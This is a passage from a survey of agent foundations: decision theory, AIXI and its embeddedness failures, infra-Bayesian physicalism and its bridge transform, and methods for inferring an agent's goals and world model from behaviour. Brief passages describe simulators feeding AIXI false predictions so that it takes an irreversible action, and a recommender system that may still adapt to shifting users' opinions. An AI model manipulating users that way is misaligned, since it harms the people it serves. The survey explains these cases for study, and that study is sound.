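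Causal decision theorists reject the last premise. In Hofstadter's game, if n of the others cooperate, a player gets 2n dollars by cooperating and 2n + 5 by defecting. Her choice doesn't affect n, so she should defect. Similarly, nothing the woman does can cause the art lover to relieve any suffering. She would give up something she values and get nothing in return. Oesterheld admits that no experiment could settle the matter. If a player cooperates and finds that her exact copy did too, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway. He cites a survey in which about 30% of philosophers favoured the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes, and about 20% favoured taking one.

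He does offer causal decision theorists some reasons to cooperate. If one of them knew that someone would copy her tomorrow and have her play Hofstadter's game against the copies, she should commit today to cooperating, because this would cause the copies to cooperate too. Her commitment could not affect civilisations that already exist independently of her. But on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches containing near-copies of her, and a commitment made now would affect all the copies that split off later. She would then have a causal reason to cooperate with those copies, though not with the art lover.

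Oesterheld also points out that she may not be completely certain of causal decision theory. If she gives some weight to evidential decision theory, and the universe contains enough agents like her, the evidential considerations could outweigh the causal ones even if she thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong. This argument will persuade her only if she accepts that an agent should average over rival decision theories as it does over possible states of the world.

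## Goals about which computations the universe runs

Dai treats the universe as a program that contains the agent's decision procedure, so his agent can reason about itself as part of the world. AIXI can't do this, because the programs it considers need not represent the machine that chooses its actions. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, which changes both the hypotheses and the goals of such an agent. An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent cares about which programs the physical universe runs and what they output.

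### An agent outside its own world

The laws of physics describe fields and particles, but AIXI has to predict what its camera will show. A usable hypothesis must therefore combine the laws with "bridge rules", which specify where the camera is in the universe and how the fields there determine each pixel. Kosoy and Appel expect the bridge rules to take more bits to write down than the laws. This undermines the reason for giving short programs more weight, which was that the world follows simple laws. Filan interviews Kosoy about the resulting problems in *14*, an episode of his podcast on AI safety research.

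The extra length may matter little for Solomonoff's method, which makes only a limited number of mistakes before it predicts as well as any given program. That limit grows in proportion to the program's length. Kosoy and Appel argue that other ways of learning can be far more sensitive to length. For example, an agent that has to find an n-bit password by trial and error needs up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra bit doubles the maximum.

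Kosoy's main example is a towel that someone throws over the camera, turning every pixel black. One hypothesis is that physics is ordinary until all the pixels turn black, when one of the constants of nature changes. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of AIXI's observations. If the whole exception takes 20 bits to describe, AIXI gives this hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Experience with an uncovered camera will never lower that ratio, because the two hypotheses agree until the towel lands. There are also many other exceptions of the same kind. A physicist would take the idea much less seriously, since a camera is a complicated object with no special role in physics.

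AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so a theory gains no advantage by making that existence likely. People, by contrast, favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains why there are people, and they then use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

A more speculative worry, which Kosoy credits to Paul Christiano, is that intelligent agents in another universe might try to influence ours. They could simulate AIXI's surroundings and store its observations somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. If this made the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, AIXI would consider it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The simulators could then feed AIXI a false prediction at a crucial moment, and it might do something irreversible before it found out. Kosoy admits that this sounds absurd, but she finds it more convincing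 the more she thinks about it. The scenario requires a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants would want to do this.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A modest repair keeps AIXI's goal and changes only its beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI treats its actions and observations as a single sequence and considers programs that produce the whole sequence.

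Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which program the universe runs. Suppose it gives equal weight to two programs, one that assigns probability 0.9 to its turning left and one that assigns probability 0.1. When it predicts what would happen if it turned left, it gives the first program a weight of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Ordinary AIXI would leave the weights equal, because its programs don't predict its actions.

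Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail to learn an extremely simple environment that always repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole run of correct echoes falls towards zero. Under AIXI's model, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because "repeat the action" is a short program that is always right.

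The result is weaker than it sounds because no program can generate the troublesome sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses it. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also find a partial repair. As with AIXI, the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, its predictions of any deterministic environment approach certainty, whatever actions it takes. It is not known whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

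A deeper difficulty is that joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so none of them describes the real world with joint AIXI in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing hypotheses one at a time cannot fix this kind of problem. Suppose two agents are learning to predict each other, and a designer adds the first agent's policy to the list of policies the second considers possible. This changes the second agent's beliefs, and so perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. The designer instead needs a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

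One known solution is a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that an alternative exists, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor. With either device, an agent can have consistent beliefs about universes that contain it and can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. It will therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a game where a causal decision theorist would defect.

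But these agents still aim for high rewards in their own observations. They have accurate beliefs about being part of the world, but no goal about the rest of it.

### Programs, outputs and physical histories

Kosoy and Appel start with a finite set of programs. Γ is the set of all ways of assigning an output to every program, and each element γ of Γ is one such assignment. If there are two programs and each outputs 0 or 1, Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of these is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. (Some programs never halt and so have no output. Γ assigns them one anyway, which does no harm because nothing that happens could ever contradict it.)

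A subset α of Γ contains the assignments compatible with a given physical history. If every γ in α gives 63 as the output of a program that multiplies 7 by 9, the universe runs this program. If one γ in α gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the history depends on the program's output, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 tiles in seven rows of nine.

A set α can also record part of the truth. Suppose a lamp lights up exactly when two programs have the same output, and nothing else depends on the programs. If the lamp is on, α can be {00, 11}. The history then contains the fact that the outputs match, but not what either output is.

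The agent's goal is a loss function L, which works like a utility function except that lower numbers are better. It assigns a number L(γ, α) to each pair in which γ belongs to α. The loss can therefore depend only on what programs output and on which of them the universe runs.

### Beliefs with a worst case

To apply such a goal, an agent needs beliefs about the physical universe and about programs. Each hypothesis comes with a set Φ of possible physical histories, described in its own terms. The terms might be atoms in one hypothesis and quantum fields in another. The hypothesis itself, Θ, is a set of probability distributions over pairs (γ, φ), where φ is a member of Φ.

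An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions where a Bayesian would use a single one. The agent assumes the worst, as in the ignorance reading of AIXI's missing probability, so it judges each option by its highest expected loss across the set.

The approach is useful to an agent that is too small to have a complete description of its world. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits follow none that the agent considers. A Bayesian agent might assume that the odd bits are fair coin flips. If a third of them are ones, this mistake can prevent the agent from learning the pattern in the even bits. An agent whose set includes every possible behaviour of the odd bits can still learn the pattern.

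### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel use a rule called the bridge transform to determine which programs the universe runs, since a hypothesis about γ and φ does not determine this on its own. As Kosoy informally explains it to Filan, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output.

The formal rule considers distributions θ over triples (γ, α, φ) and accepts those that meet two conditions.

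1. In every triple with positive probability, γ belongs to α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace γ by s(γ) in every triple, leaving α and φ as they were. Delete the probability of any triple in which s(γ) does not belong to α. If α is then ignored, what remains must belong to Θ.

The sets in this theory also contain distributions whose total probability is less than 1, so deleting probability is allowed. The second condition enforces the meaning of α. If a physical history is compatible with every assignment in α, swapping one of these assignments for another should give a combination that the hypothesis also allows.

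The smallest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1}. Suppose a screen displays the output, and the agent has no idea what the output will be. Then Θ contains every distribution over the two pairs (0, "screen shows 0") and (1, "screen shows 1").

The transform rejects α = {0, 1} when the output is 0 and the screen shows 0. If s changes every output to 1, the probability stays because 1 belongs to α, but it is now on the pair (1, "screen shows 0"), which the hypothesis Θ excludes. If α = {0}, the same change gives an output outside α, so the probability disappears and nothing remains to conflict with Θ. The transform therefore accepts α = {0} and, by the same reasoning, α = {1} when the output is 1, so the universe runs the program.

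Now suppose the screen is blank whatever the program outputs. If the output is 0 and α = {0, 1}, changing the output to 1 gives the pair (1, "blank"), which the hypothesis allows, so the transform accepts {0, 1}. It also accepts {0}, for the same reason as before. The program therefore may or may not be running.

A faulty screen that shows the right digit 90% of the time gives an intermediate result. The probability θ gives to α = {0, 1} together with a screen showing 0 has to fit both hypotheses about the output, so it can't exceed 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1. The same is true for a screen showing 1, so the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.2. This makes sense because a screen that shows a random digit 20% of the time and the true output 80% of the time would be wrong in 10% of cases.

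The blank screen also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. Suppose an agent gives each output a probability of 1/2. If θ gave α = {0, 1} a probability of 1, changing every output to 0 would produce a distribution in which 0 is certain, which contradicts the agent's hypothesis. For ordinary Bayesian beliefs, the transform therefore implies that more or less every program is always running.

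### How the agent finds itself and chooses

The agent knows its own program, which takes a history of observations and actions and outputs an action. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what the universe would be like if its program output "raise the left hand" after seeing a red room, and if it output "raise the right hand" instead. If the two universes differ, the universe runs the agent's program on that input, so the agent sees a red room.

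This replaces the bridge rules. The hypothesis can describe the universe impartially, and the agent works out its place in it. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when a towel covers the camera would have to specify the camera in physical terms, or include the agent's source code, so it would be very long and have very little weight. A theory that explains why the agent exists also has more influence on its choices, because the agent's actions make no difference in a universe that never runs its program.

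To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the distributions in which its program behaves as the policy prescribes, and takes the worst expected loss among them:

Loss(π) = max_θ Σ θ(γ, α) L(γ, α)

The agent then chooses the policy with the lowest loss. The physical history φ does not appear in the formula. If the agent has several hypotheses, it applies the bridge transform to each, discards φ, and only then averages the results. The hypotheses can therefore describe physics in completely different terms.

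Updateless decision theory would require the agent's program to follow the policy on every input. Kosoy and Appel require it only when the universe has also run the program at each earlier point in the agent's remembered history. Otherwise the agent would have to answer for simulations of itself with false memories, and it could never trust its own memory enough to learn anything. (Going to sleep does no damage, because the sequence of observations and actions picks up where it left off.)

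### The monotonicity principle

The transform accepted both {0} and {0, 1} for the blank screen. In general, if it accepts a set α, it also accepts any subset of α that contains γ. An agent can therefore be certain that the universe runs a given program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy's explanation is that any description of the universe may be incomplete. Structures finer than quantum fields could be running programs nobody has noticed.

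Together with the worst-case rule, this has a strange effect. Suppose an agent gives a loss of 1 to any universe that runs a certain program and 0 to any other. In the worst case, the program is always running, so the agent's expected loss is 1 whatever it does. More generally, the agent will make the same choices if someone replaces its loss function by

L\*(γ, α) = the highest L(γ, α′) for any subset α′ of α that contains γ.

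Under L\*, running fewer programs never lowers the loss. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Let R be the program that computes the agent's action after it sees the red room, and G the program that does so after it sees the green room. The agent finds the red room agonising and the green one delightful, and would rather not exist than be only in the red room. Ignoring the programs' outputs, its losses might be as follows.

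| Programs the universe runs | Loss the agent starts with | Loss that guides its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 10 |
| R only | 10 | 10 |
| G only | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Not existing gets a loss of 10 because, in the worst case, the agent is in the red room. Whatever numbers the agent starts with, running neither program ends up worst or tied for worst, and running both ends up best or tied for best.

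Under the principle, destroying everything an agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. The original theory therefore cannot represent the preferences of the many people who believe that a world of constant agony would be worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel construct a loss function for selfish agents. It assigns each history that the agent experiences the loss of its worst possible continuation, and the total loss is the lowest of these. If one copy of the agent lives a full life with a loss of 2 and another lives a full life with a loss of 9, the total loss is 2. If something destroys the first copy halfway through its life, that copy's loss becomes the highest that any continuation of its life could have had.

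Kosoy and Appel were unsure what to make of this. They thought that people might not be agents of this kind, or that the formalism might be wrong. An agent that seems to prefer death to suffering may instead be giving some probability to a tolerable afterlife. They also considered accepting the principle.

They thought a machine with a monotonic version of its user's goals would usually still do what the user wanted. It would go wrong if it had to choose between the end of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds and judge them by the best one. For example, a machine that had to satisfy both Alice and Bob might create a world to suit each of them, and Alice's world might contain what Bob considers atrocities.

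### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Ogren published a "conservative" bridge transform, based on Kosoy's mathematics, that removes the restriction. It starts with the distributions the original transform accepts and keeps only those whose probability could not be moved to larger sets α. It then adds the distributions that result from changing γ within α, as in the second condition, and all mixtures of these.

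For the blank screen, only α = {0, 1} remains, so the agent can be certain that the program isn't running. For the working screen, α still contains only the output. The agent with the two rooms can now act on its original losses and prefer not existing to being only in the red room. Selfish agents with several copies also no longer have to judge their situation by the best-off copy.

The drawback is that learning more can introduce possibilities that the agent had excluded. Suppose that an agent with a blank screen proves that the program's output is 0. Its new hypothesis is a special case of the old one, but the agent has gone from being certain that α = {0, 1}, which means that the program isn't running, to being certain that α = {0}, which means that it is. Learning physical facts can have the same effect. If the agent looks more closely at the blank screen and sees a faint digit that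 matches the output, it learns that a program it had confidently ruled out is running.

The original transform never behaves like this, because it leaves open every possibility of further programs. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. When Ogren wrote, it was unknown whether it does, because the theory had no results about learning.

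Kosoy's interpretation of quantum mechanics, which she describes to Filan, may also depend on monotonicity. In it, every measurable quantity has a definite value. The usual rule gives the probabilities for each quantity separately, and the hypothesis places no constraint on the correlations between them. Because of the monotonicity principle, the worst case is a universe that runs as few programs as possible, and Kosoy believes this reproduces the standard predictions. Several of the proofs use the principle, so it is unclear which results would hold without it.

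### One domain for every agent

Two Cartesian agents with different sensors have utility functions on different sets, so it's hard to define what it means for a robot to want exactly what its owner wants. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, every agent's loss function L applies to the same pairs (γ, α), so the robot has its owner's goal if it has the same L.

This also clarifies selfish goals. Suppose a robot's owner wants the universe to run her own program with the experience of a warm bath as its input. A robot with the same loss function would want her to have the bath, while a robot that applied the same rule to its own program would want the bath for itself.

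Two agents with the same loss function can still disagree about which programs are running, because α depends on a hypothesis. If an agent's hypothesis fixes the output of a program, the program counts as running, as in the case of the agent with the proof. What the universe runs may therefore seem to depend on the observer. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself part of the universe, so once it knows the output, the universe contains a record of it. Another agent that knew this would have to agree that the program is running. Kosoy hopes to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe will reach agreement in general, but this was still a conjecture in 2022.

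Even with a shared domain, a designer also has to choose which programs to put in the goal. Kosoy handles changes of ontology by stipulating that computations are the right ontology for goals. The diamond maximiser can then keep the same loss function when it moves from atomic to nuclear physics, since only Φ changes, but its designer still has to describe diamond in terms of programs.

Kosoy and Appel show how to do this for a simpler goal, creating gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and gliders are small patterns that move across it. A stretch of the grid's history counts as real if the universe runs the programs that compute each cell from the earlier cells that influence it. For diamond, the designer would choose a theory of physics in which diamond can be defined, and count a history as real if the universe runs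 the programs that compute how it unfolds under that theory. Different theories would give definitions that agree in our universe but not in others, and Kosoy and Appel think no choice is uniquely right. They don't know how to handle theories that involve chance.

The unusual diamond from the earlier example would still be a problem. The old atomic theory cannot represent a carbon nucleus with eight neutrons turning into nitrogen. When this happens, the diamond stops behaving as the old theory predicts, and the universe may no longer count as running the programs that define the goal.

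The claim that the theory covers unobserved things is better supported. AIXI's utility functions could not distinguish a program that simulates a city full of people from a lookup table that sends the same observations. A physicalist agent can care about the difference, because the simulation runs the programs that compute what the people think and feel, and the lookup table need not run them. The bodyguard robot can want someone to go on living after the robot is destroyed, because her life is a computation that continues without it. An agent can also care about a galaxy whose light never reaches it, as long as its hypothesis about the universe includes that galaxy.

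L can depend on the outputs of programs that nothing runs, because γ assigns an output to every program. But if nothing in the physical history depends on a program, the second condition of the transform requires the agent to consider every possible output, and the worst-case rule then selects the one the agent likes least. So a mathematician of this kind could never take comfort in a result that left no trace in the universe, including in her own head.

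### Only computations matter

A physicalist agent cannot care what a computation runs on. If it wants trees, a complete simulation of a tree is as good as a tree. Filan asks Kosoy about two worlds, a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates classical physics and a classical universe containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. If both worlds run the same programs, every loss function assigns them the same loss. The agent also could not want chairs if the universe is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is fundamentally quantum, another case Filan asks about.

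Kosoy says that one can find this objectionable, or find it liberating because it removes any need to worry about whether we live in a simulation. It also makes the objection to Nozick's machine depend on what the machine computes. If the machine only stimulates a novelist's brain so that she seems to have readers, nothing runs the programs that would be her readers, and a physicalist who wants readers should refuse to plug in. If the machine simulates the readers in full, she has no such reason to refuse. Someone who agrees with Nozick that contact with a deeper reality matters would still object, but the theory cannot represent that objection.

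The same rule applies to the agent's own thoughts. An agent that predicts every detail of how a person would suffer in some situation runs that computation and so causes the suffering. With the conservative transform, an agent can want to avoid this. It could use rough methods to conclude that the person would suffer, without working out exactly how. But an agent that is too cautious about running the wrong computation may not learn much, and Ogren suggests it might need to tolerate a small amount of this risk.

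Exact copies of a computation count only once, because the set α can show that the universe runs a program on a certain input, but not how many times. Kosoy thinks there is no fact about the number anyway. Two servers in separate rooms that run the same program seem to run two copies. If someone moves them into the same room, or replaces them with one computer that performs every step twice to catch errors, it becomes unclear what separates one copy from the other. Thickening a computer's wires doesn't seem to make it run more copies.

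So when the program simulates a city twice in parallel, the second run adds nothing. If a speck of dust falls in one of the cities and somebody notices it, the two runs are no longer the same computation, and the goal can count both. Anyone who believes it is worse for two people to be in identical pain than for one will find it hard to accept that a speck of dust could determine whether the second run counts.

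### What remains to be proved

Kosoy and Appel designed their theory for agents that learn, but when Kosoy spoke to Filan they had not yet proved any bound on how much such an agent loses through ignorance. She expected a simple bound to hold: if an agent could discover which universe it was in through an experiment that lost it little, it should do about as well as an agent that knew from the start. In 2025, Ogren still considered the lack of a theory of learning the biggest gap.

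The theory provably agrees with the standard one in environments with a clear boundary between the agent and the world, provided that the agent's computer cannot simulate the agent in situations that never arise. When such an environment is translated into a physicalist hypothesis, the original bridge transform gives every policy the same loss as it has for a selfish Cartesian agent. If the computer can run such simulations, the two theories disagree, because a physicalist agent that simulates itself expects to experience what happens in the simulations.

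## What behaviour reveals about an agent's concerns

The theories so far derive what an agent should do from its goal. An observer usually has to infer the goal from what the agent does. If she sees an agent repair a lamp every time it goes out, the agent may want light, may want a gauge to read "on", or may want something else that repairing the lamp helps to achieve.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

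Some goals fit everything an agent could do. A constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same score, makes every policy optimal. Another kind of goal is made to measure. Take any policy π that never randomises, and let

u(τ) = 1 if every action aₜ in τ is the one that π prescribes after hₜ, and 0 otherwise.

Following π has an expected utility of 1, and any policy with some chance of acting differently has less. By this method even a stone is a perfectly successful agent, whose goal is to lie still. (A policy that randomises can't be the only best policy for any goal. Its expected utility is an average over policies that don't randomise, and at least one of those must do as well.)

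Unlike the constant function, a made-to-measure function predicts every action, but nobody can write it down without already knowing the whole policy.

Behaviour might at least rule out some types of goal. In a Cartesian world model, a utility function can depend on the environment, on observations, on internal states or on actions. Suppose the whole environment is one switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone at each step. An agent that flips it every time seems not to have a goal about the environment, because an agent with such a goal would stop once the switch was in the position it preferred. Similarly, an agent that keeps cycling through the same internal states, when it could stay in one, seems not to have a goal about internal states alone.

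A commenter objected that this argument overlooks the constant utility function, under which flipping the switch forever is optimal. The argument's proponents conceded the point and added the assumption that no two trajectories have the same utility. They thought this plausible for a complicated goal about something simple, such as a short list of actions, but probably not for a simple goal about the state of the world. The argument also depends on the goal staying the same over time. An agent that wants the switch up at even-numbered steps and down at odd-numbered ones has a goal about the environment, but it will flip the switch at every step.

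As the lamp example showed, any goal about the world has a counterpart W that scores only the agent's own history and, under a given world-model, ranks all policies as the original goal does. So even when the goal is sensible, someone who watches the agent act under that one world-model cannot tell which of the two goals it has.

### Goals and competence

Methods that infer goals from behaviour usually assume that the behaviour is optimal, or optimal apart from random mistakes, but people's mistakes are more systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who must infer a person's goal and her degree of rationality together.

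The observer is assumed to know the environment and the person's entire policy π, which makes his task as easy as possible. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, errors and biases. The pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π.

A person's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, because each one explains the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns her policy, π. The consequences for a machine that tries to serve her could be severe. Whatever policy the machine follows, for some reward function its regret (the amount by which it falls short of the best policy) is at least half the largest regret possible.

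Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No pair that explains π can be much simpler than π itself, since applying p to R gives π. But three useless pairs are barely more complex than π:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
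- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negatives of those rewards.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a pair (p, R) explains some behaviour, so does the pair (−p, −R), where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. An agent that keeps a lamp lit may want light and be good at getting it, or it may want darkness and always choose the action that serves this goal worst. The second explanation is only slightly longer than the first.

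Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the useless ones. A reasonable explanation has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their minds when challenged. All of these results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, since someone could contrive a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest.

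People often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They call these normative assumptions and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. An observer needs such assumptions even to decide what a goal is about. An agent that alters a gauge showing whether a lamp is on may want the gauge to read "on", or it may want the lamp on and plan too poorly to see that altering the gauge won't help.

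### Changing what actions do

An observer who assumes that an agent is competent can learn more about what it cares about by changing the effects of its actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of Mr Jones, who has green grass and turns on a sprinkler. If he waters the grass to make it green, he should water it less after someone replaces it with a kind that needs less water. If he would still water it just as much, making it green was probably not his reason.

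*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. The mouse should choose left instead if it knows the ice has become so slippery that it usually goes the wrong way, or if someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left.

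The mouse responds to changes in how its position depends on its choice, and to changes in how the cheese depends on its position. To find out which of these it cares about for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut the connection between them. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it has no reason to respond to the ice. Its position was only a means. In general, an agent values a variable for its own sake if it meets two conditions:

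1. The agent's policy still responds to changes in how the variable comes about, even when the variable no longer affects anything else.
2. This response disappears when the agent's decision no longer affects anything.

The same test distinguishes a goal about the lamp from a goal about the gauge. Suppose someone has locked the gauge so that the agent can't alter it. The agent can use a repair kit, which works 90% of the time, or call an electrician, which works 80% of the time. The experimenter then replaces the kit with one that works only 50% of the time, and tells the agent.

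| Agent's goal | Gauge shows the state of the lamp | A coin flip sets the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | switches to the electrician | switches to the electrician |
| Gauge reads "on" | switches to the electrician | has no reason to switch |

When the gauge is accurate, both agents respond to the worse kit, so we can't tell from the experiment which goal the agent has. The experiment becomes informative once the lamp no longer affects the gauge.

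This experiment also distinguishes the lamp goal from the W of the original example, which gave a score of 1 to any history in which the agent repairs the lamp and sees "on". When a coin flip sets the gauge, an agent with that W expects the same score from the kit and the electrician, however bad the kit is. But the experimenter's announcement is itself an observation, so a longer W could score histories differently depending on the announcement, and reproduce every choice of an agent that cares about the lamp. A goal of doing whatever such an agent would do is even harder to rule out, because it fits every experiment and takes only a few more words to describe than the lamp goal.

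Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and utilities in a system. Each agent's decisions must be connected to its utilities and separate from those of other agents. Agents must maximise expected utility after every intervention, which requires them to know about it. They must break ties in a fixed order. Otherwise, the agent with the random gauge might switch to the electrician for no reason. Only decisions may respond to other parts of the system in the way the two conditions describe. Experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

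The second assumption, that the agent is competent, is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. An agent that wanted darkness but always chose its worst option would respond to every experiment exactly as a competent agent that wanted light would. The experiments would still show that the agent's goal is about the lamp, but we can't infer which state of the lamp it prefers without assuming competence.

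Levine describes a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat still turns the air conditioner on whenever the room gets cold, which makes the room colder. So a thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a machine-learning system whose training has ended is usually an agent only when considered together with its training process. The evidence about its goal is how the training would have gone in a different environment.

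The test can contradict a goal's official description. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, designers want to stop a recommendation system from pushing users towards extreme opinions that make their clicks easier to predict. They reward it for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so the system seems to gain nothing by changing those opinions. But if the designers built that model from past users' clicks, and those users had reacted differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would have been different, and so would the system's policy. The system may therefore still be adapting to the ways it can influence people.

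### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

Two theorems show that behaviour can reveal an agent's world-model in great detail if the observer already knows the agent's goal.

Suppose a doctor wants only to cure patients, and each patient has type 1 or type 2 of a disease. She can't tell the types apart. Treatment B cures 60% of type 2 patients and no others. Treatment A cures only type 1 patients. An observer wants to know how often the doctor thinks A cures them. He varies the proportion of type 1 patients, tells her the proportion each time, and finds that she switches from B to A when it passes 3/7. At that point she must expect both treatments to cure the same share of patients. If she thinks A cures a fraction x of type 1 patients, then (3/7)x = (4/7) × 0.6, so x = 0.8.

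In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this trick into a general method. They consider a single decision whose utility function the observer knows. The decision must not affect the other variables that the utility depends on, so labelling a picture qualifies but repairing a lamp does not. The best policy must also depend on the environment, or the agent could succeed while knowing nothing about it. The experimenter changes variables in the environment, for example by fixing a value or reversing it, and the agent adapts to each change and each random mixture of changes.

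They prove that, for almost all such tasks, if an agent always adapts optimally, its policies determine the causal relations and probabilities of every variable that influences its utility. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links and in which the error in each probability is at most γ(δ). This bound is 0 when δ is 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an agent with a slightly inaccurate causal model can find policies with correspondingly small regret.

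Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a large enough range of goals that take many steps, the probabilities with which its actions change the state of the environment can be estimated from its policy. Levine reports that when the goals chain together n sub-goals, the bound on the error in each estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This holds even for agents that usually fail. The result does not extend to agents that look only one step ahead, which can act optimally without having learned these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) is a follow-up on agents that see only part of their environment.

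In the first theorem the observer knows the agent's utility function, and in the second he sets its goals, so neither theorem can be used to find out what an agent wants when the observer doesn't already know. Suppose the doctor believes that treatment A always works on type 1 patients, but values a cure by A at only 0.8 of a cure by treatment B, perhaps because of A's side effects. She would switch treatments at the same proportion as if she believed that A worked on 80% of type 1 patients and valued both cures equally. The experiment determines only the product of how well she thinks the treatment works and how much she values the result.

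An observer could use the theorems indirectly, by setting an agent many goals to find out what it believes and then watching what it does when left alone. The observer would then have only the agent's concerns left to infer, provided the agent pursues the assigned goals competently and does not change its beliefs afterwards.

### Empty explanations and useful ones

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that treating something as an agent means taking the intentional stance towards it, which is justified if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict what it does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* uses this standard to deal with constant utility functions. It calls a variable a non-trivial agent only if the variable behaves differently in at least two situations that differ in how the other variables work. The rock in the pipe fails this condition. Mr Jones meets it, because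 he changes his watering to suit the grass. But the condition concerns only what the agent does, not the goal someone attributes to it, and a constant utility function still fits everything Mr Jones does. To exclude that explanation, an observer has to compare how well different goals predict his behaviour.

The paper makes such a comparison for groups by simulating five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much pollution to allow. It tests whether a model that treats each country as a single agent with its own utility function can predict what happens when the citizens' preferences change. The result depended on the voting system. When the system chose the median vote, the model's error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that always predicted the original result. When a random citizen decided for each country, treating the countries as agents gave worse predictions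 than the baseline, with an error 9.3% higher.

What a system cares about can also depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. In a common design for learning systems, one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction, so neither component aims at the reward itself. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves, for a one-step version, that a simpler model is also correct, in which the two components form a single agent whose utility is the reward.

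Other researchers look at a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project that studies "interpretation maps", which translate each physical state of a system into beliefs and goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines when such an interpretation is consistent for problems like those in the standard model. Roughly, when an input changes the system's internal state, the attributed beliefs must change by Bayes's rule, and the actions must suit the beliefs and the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is about attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops a mathematical treatment using coinduction, a technique for reasoning about processes that never end.

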